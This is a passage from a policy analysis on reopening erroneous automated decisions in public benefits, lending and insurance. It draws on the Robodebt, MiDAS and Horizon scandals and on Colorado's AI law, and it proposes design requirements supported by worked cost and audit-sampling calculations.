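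Nearly all the group exonerations Keever describes are for minor crimes. Prosecutors still review murders and sexual offences one by one, partly because they fear freeing someone guilty. Keever wants them to lean towards setting convictions aside even in serious cases once they find a pattern of misconduct, with independent panels helping to investigate. This need not mean release, because prosecutors can still retry the case or offer a plea. Keever's own client, Leon Benson, spent 24 years in prison for murder before a detective admitted that he routinely withheld his handwritten notes from prosecutors. Other people whom that detective investigated may be in prison for the same reason.

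The main reason for caution in reopening serious criminal cases is the risk of releasing a violent person. This reason carries less weight for most automated decisions. Wrongly restoring a benefit, for example, costs money but does not create that risk.

### The steps of a bulk reopening

Some event has to trigger the reopening. In all three software scandals, it was a lawsuit or its aftermath, years after the first sign of trouble. An earlier trigger is often available, because a supplier that corrects a fault for future claims has in effect confirmed that the faulty version processed earlier ones. A single successful appeal could also be the trigger, if the reviewer recorded that the software caused the error.

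The agency must then *find the affected group*. If Palmer's program refused 40,000 claims, 6,000 of the files contained a surgeon's report with the word "permanent", and corrected software reached a different answer in 1,500, officials would have 1,500 files to look at. The search has to cover the original reports, because a search of only the data that the program extracted would find "temporary" in Palmer's record and miss her. The group also has to include everyone affected by the fault, whichever organisation used the system, or it will leave people out as the Horizon Act did.

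The burden of proof for each member of the group can fall on different parties. In Texas the prisoner first had to connect his case to the pattern. In Massachusetts prosecutors had to defend individual convictions, and under the Horizon Act nobody could defend a conviction. The Massachusetts method fits a case like Palmer's reasonably well, because an agency that still thinks a refusal was right can check the file and give its reasons.

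The group can receive a correction automatically or by application. Australia repaid Robodebt money without waiting for claims. The Horizon Act cleared people automatically but left them to apply for compensation. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes that claims process as slow and adversarial. Dutch parents in the childcare benefits scandal also had to register. If Palmer's agency wrote to the 1,500 people and 60 per cent replied, requiring applications would leave 600 refusals in place, probably including those of the people least able to deal with official letters.

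The remedy has to cover more than the decision. A corrected program may also show that the agency paid some people by mistake, and a bulk reopening that took those grants back could do as much harm as the original fault. People who lost money may also have lost other things as a result. Michigan had seized wages and tax refunds, and it returned about $21 million in 2017, but people who wanted damages had to sue. The state argued that they had missed the six-month deadline for giving notice. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the six months ran from the seizure of the money, not from the letter announcing the fraud finding. That saved the claims of two of the three men who had brought the case, but the third, Karl Williams, had still missed the deadline.

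## Design requirements for correctable automated decisions

Legal scholars have proposed safeguards for automated decisions since at least 2008, but most of them help people who object in time. They do little for someone like Palmer, whose refusal became final before she knew the program had misread her file.

### Earlier proposals

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) proposed that every government software system keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step. Hearing officers would learn about people's tendency to trust computers, and would have to explain in detail how far they had relied on one. Agencies would test the software on invented cases with known answers before launch and whenever the policy changed.

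American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Citron argues that this test works badly for software, because finding a fault is a one-time expense that can help thousands of people. A $200,000 expert examination looks wasteful for Palmer's $20,000 claim alone, but if the same fault caused 10,000 wrong refusals, the examination costs $20 per refusal. Citron's safeguards would improve Palmer's hearing, but they would not give her a hearing after the appeal deadline.

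*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in the United States. It describes two choices for lawmakers, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises. Lawmakers can fix the details in advance, including time limits, or state a general right and leave the details to others. They can also choose whether to regulate only the procedure or to list the grounds for a challenge too. If complaints have a fixed time limit, the decision becomes final when that limit passes, so lawmakers still have to decide what happens to errors found later.

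*The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, October 2026) proposes that inferences about people, such as a "high risk" label, should expire after a set period unless somebody reassesses them. Nobody would have to complain first. The paper mainly addresses records that are accurate but old, and it treats wrongful convictions as a separate problem. If the "temporary" label on Palmer's back injury expired in 2028, the agency would have to reassess the injury, but the expiry alone would not entitle her to the two years of benefits she had missed.

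Among the American states that have tried, Colorado has gone furthest towards putting such ideas into law. Its new act starts on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). After an unfavourable decision, people can have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for human review. But employers do not have to correct predictions or scores, and must offer a review only where it is "commercially reasonable" (Venable, 2026, *Colorado's New AI Law*).

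The evidence on reopening supports eight requirements, which these proposals cover only in part.

### Reopen visible errors without new facts

An agency should correct a decision that was wrong given the information already in its file, even if the person affected has no new facts to offer. In a benefits system like VA's, a rule that allowed corrections only when there were new facts would prevent an estimated 10 to 40 per cent of them. Germany already imposes a duty of this kind on its social benefits agencies.

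Repeated requests mainly take up reading time, but they could also produce wrong grants. If each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad claim, someone who submits one ten times has a 40 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The agency could therefore allow one full rereading. After that, a person would have to point to a page or rule that no reviewer had addressed, as Palmer could with page nine.

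### Count deadlines from discovery

Palmer's time limit for seeking a correction should start on the day she learned of the misreading, or reasonably could have. US law already has a similar rule for prisoners who discover new facts, and German law gives people three months from the day they learn of a ground for reopening a decision.

If there is also an outer limit, the agency should base it on how long its errors take to surface. Based on the curve fitted to American exonerations, the limit would have to be about 22 years to cover nine in ten of the errors that people eventually discover. Errors in benefit decisions probably surface sooner, but agencies would have to publish their own figures to show it. The first figures will make these delays look too short because they leave out errors that have not yet surfaced, so starting with a long limit and shortening it later is safer.

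Late claims make budgets less predictable, and people will argue about who knew what and when. A letter telling claimants about a known fault would, in many cases, establish when they learned of it. A cap on back pay like Germany's would limit the amount owed.

### Keep records as long as the right to reopen

A right to reopen a decision in year four is of little use if the agency deleted the file in year one. In Stewart's collection of lawsuits, challengers who had no evidence about the system rarely won.

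The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as amended by the Senate on 6 May, requires organisations to keep records for at least three years after a decision, which is much better than the EU's six-month minimum for logs. But these are the records needed to show compliance, such as software version numbers, and they might not include Palmer's medical reports.

Some facts never reach the file. Citron describes benefit systems in which staff listened to a claimant and entered only their own conclusion, without recording what she had said or who had assessed it. Later reviewers cannot check such an entry.

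Storage is cheap. At 10 megabytes a file, a million decisions take up 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Privacy is a more serious concern. Locking the file after the appeal deadline would help, and it fits the distinction Fenwick and colleagues draw between keeping a record and using it.

### Re-examine decisions at random

Each year, somebody should re-examine a random sample of all decisions, including grants and refusals that nobody has challenged. In VA's automated death benefits, a random sample exposed defective letters that few survivors had reason to question.

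An outside auditor with no stake in the agency's accuracy rate should draw the sample of decisions to audit and decide what counts as an error. Most audited decisions turn out to be right, so an agency could argue that the money would do more good if spent on initial decisions. That argument would be reasonable if the audit worked no better than the quality checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which reviewed its own decisions.

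### Give the second decision to someone independent

Another language model may repeat the first one's mistake, so a person should read the original documents. Under the Colorado bill, a reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. The state's draft rules would also require reviewers to be independent where feasible and bar them from using automated decision technology to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

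But the bill does not count a tool as automated decision technology if a person uses it solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A tool that left the surgeon's opinion out of its summary might therefore fall outside the law, even though the omission could decide Palmer's case. Reviewers with 300 pages to read need software that finds documents, but they should still have to open the originals.

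Human review can also make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, warns in its comments on the draft rules that overriding a tested model could bring back discrimination (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules*, 2026).

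These are good reasons not to let reviewers override a score on a hunch. A reviewer should have to name the error and the evidence for it, and auditors should sample reversals as well as first decisions. The association also objects to treating a reversal as a sign of meaningful review, rightly pointing out that a careless reviewer can reverse a decision too.

### Let a proven defect reopen every affected case

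Once someone shows that software makes a particular mistake, the agency should find and correct the other decisions that mistake affected. In Robodebt and MiDAS, a single faulty method harmed many people, few of whom could get the error corrected on their own.

This rule gives an agency a reason not to admit a defect, since one admission could reopen 10,000 cases. The trigger should therefore include events the agency does not control, such as an auditor's finding or a supplier's correction. The Colorado bill already requires developers to tell customers about updates likely to change a system's results. Such a notice could start a search of old decisions, though someone would first have to check whether the update fixed a fault or only changed a preference.

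### Limit reopening against a person

An agency should need stronger grounds to withdraw an approval than to correct a refusal, as American and German law already require in many cases.

This protection lets some people keep public money they weren't entitled to. It may also lead officials to refuse more doubtful claims, because the agency can't recover money it grants by mistake. A compromise is to stop future payments after notice and a hearing, without demanding repayment from someone who acted honestly. The agency then loses less by granting a doubtful claim, and the recipient doesn't face a sudden debt.

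### Make the effects reversible

Correcting a decision doesn't help much if its effects are permanent. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) classifies actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. An agency can reverse a hold on a payment and usually compensate someone for a month's missed benefit, but it can't undo an eviction after another family has moved in.

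If an agency gets 3 per cent of reversible decisions wrong and later corrects 80 per cent of those errors, 0.6 per cent of those decisions stay wrong. Irreversible decisions cannot be corrected later, so to do as well, the agency would need to get only 0.6 per cent of them wrong initially. That is one-fifth of the initial error rate for reversible decisions, and the rate should be lower still if the harm is greater.

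A *stay* postpones the effect of a decision while somebody reviews it. Bellovin's *Contestability* explains that American welfare payments must continue until the recipient has received due process. According to Ogletree Deakins, the draft Colorado rules would also suspend an unfavourable outcome, where possible, while a company corrects wrong data. A stay would not help Palmer, because she was not yet receiving anything. A provisional payment could help, but she might have to repay it if she lost.

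Pausing debt collection costs less than it may seem. If an agency pauses 10,000 debts of $2,000 for six months, and borrowing costs it 4 per cent a year, the pause costs it $400,000, or $40 a case. Some people will move away or become unable to pay, and others will object only to gain time. Ending the pause after the first independent review would limit such delays.

*Staged action* puts the most harmful step last. For a suspected overpayment, an agency could confirm that its letter arrived, have a person check the calculation, offer repayment in instalments and only then deduct money from wages. MiDAS recorded fraud without confirming that its questionnaire had arrived.

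The last check should come just before the action, since the facts may have changed after the approval. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an AI agent may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 by itself. It approves $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the money goes out, so the payment needs a senior employee's approval. In a scripted test of 42 cases, their method identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated and stopped 14 of those actions in time. The test shows how the method works but not how well it would perform in a real agency. Some of the method's developers also appear to work for a company that sells such controls.

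### An agency with a million decisions a year

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 3 per cent of them wrong, or 30,000. To estimate that rate, it re-examines a random sample. If *p* is the error rate and *e* the margin of error, the sample size for 95 per cent confidence is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*² = 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,470

Re-examining about 4,500 decisions is therefore enough to estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point. Reviewers would find around 135 wrong decisions, from which the agency could estimate that it makes 25,000 to 35,000 a year.

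That calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong decision, but some errors may be hidden. If a quarter of the errors are hidden, reviewers would find an error rate of only 2.25 per cent even if they investigated perfectly. If only 40 per cent are visible in the files and reviewers read nothing else, they would find 1.2 per cent. The agency should publish the rate together with what its reviewers examined.

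To compare an open rule with a new-facts rule, the example needs more assumptions, all of them invented:

- All 30,000 wrong decisions are refusals. Of these, 12,000 contain a visible error, 10,500 a new-fact error and 7,500 a hidden one. The agency also correctly refuses 270,000 people.
- Under the open rule, 4,800 people with a visible error ask for a rereading, and reviewers correct three-quarters of those decisions.
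- Under either rule, 5,250 people with a new-fact error bring the evidence, and four in five succeed.
- Among the other 277,500 people, 27,750 ask for a rereading under the open rule, and 11,100 bring new evidence under either rule. None of them succeeds.
- Under the new-facts rule, a third of the people who would have asked for a rereading attach something new. Their chances of success stay the same, and the agency turns the rest away at no cost.
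- Rereading a file takes one hour, and examining new evidence takes four.

| Rule | Requests examined | Hours of work | Corrections | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rule | 48,900 | 97,950 | 7,800 | 12.6 |
| New-facts rule, a third attach something new | 27,200 | 108,800 | 5,400 | 20.1 |
| New-facts rule, one in ten attaches something new | 19,605 | 78,420 | 4,560 | 17.2 |

If a third of people attach something new, the new-facts rule produces 2,400 fewer corrections than the open rule and takes more work, because it replaces one-hour rereadings with four-hour investigations. It saves time only if fewer than one in four people attach something new. In the last row, it saves 19,530 hours but loses 3,240 corrections, so the open rule's extra corrections take about six hours each.

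The result depends heavily on how long new evidence takes to examine. If staff could deal with a repeated doctor's letter in one hour, the new-facts rule in the second row would take 76,250 hours, well below the open rule. AI-written filings would instead favor the open rule. If they doubled the 27,750 hopeless requests for rereading, the open rule would take 125,700 hours and the new-facts rule would take 145,800, assuming four hours for each new document.

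Even the open rule leaves 22,200 wrong decisions in place, mostly because people do not ask for a correction or have no evidence. The audit directly corrects only about 100 and takes 18,000 hours, assuming four hours per re-examination. It can lead to many more corrections by exposing a defect. If one software fault caused 1,200 of the visible errors, the sample would contain about five of them, with a chance of less than 1 per cent that it contained none.

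Suppose a fault affects 1,200 people. If reviewers recognise the common cause and a rerun finds nine in ten of the affected files, the agency can correct 1,080 decisions at an hour each. Only 360 of the 1,200 people would have won by asking for a correction. However, a fault that affects 12 people a year would not appear in about 95 out of 100 samples.

### Lenders and insurers

Private companies can correct a wrong input or reread a file as easily as an agency can, but several other requirements suit lenders less well. The American Financial Services Association points out that a customer who applies for credit in a shop expects an answer in seconds. A lender can't hold the sale open for weeks while somebody reviews a refusal, and by the time the review ends, the customer may have paid another way.

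Bulk reopening also works differently for loans. Weiss's income in 2026 is weak evidence of whether she can repay a loan in 2031, so the bank shouldn't just grant the old application. It could notify everyone affected by the fault, remove any trace of the refusal from their records and invite them to apply again. Compensation for losses caused by the refusal would be harder to calculate than unpaid benefits.

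Under the draft Colorado rules, a person's word is enough to show that data are wrong if the company did not get the data from that person and has no documents to support them. The association objects that lenders seldom hold the documents behind a credit report, so a borrower could have a real bankruptcy treated as an error by denying it. It proposes instead that lenders be allowed to investigate or send the borrower to the credit bureau's dispute process, which seems reasonable if the lender then reconsiders the loan.

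Lenders also worry that revealing scores and inputs would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. An outside auditor could inspect the model in confidence. Stewart proposes letting people test altered inputs without seeing how the model works, and Huang and Grote propose something similar.

The cost per decision can be high for a small company. To estimate a 3 per cent error rate within half a percentage point, a lender with 10,000 decisions a year would have to re-examine about 3,100 of them. A margin of one point would take about 1,000. One member of the association estimated that complying with the Colorado rules would cost over $200,000 for employment decisions alone, of which there are ten to fifteen a year. That figure comes from an opponent of the rules, but there are few others to compare it with. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on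 the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has not published a cost analysis.

Insurance claims are closer to public benefits. The insurer has promised to pay if certain events happen, so a later reviewer can check whether they did, and the company can pay what it owes with interest. Nearly all the requirements therefore fit claims, including bulk reopening. Decisions about whom to insure are more like lending, except that an insurer can refund someone it overcharged. A refund is not enough for someone who was refused cover and then fell ill, so refusals need more checking beforehand.
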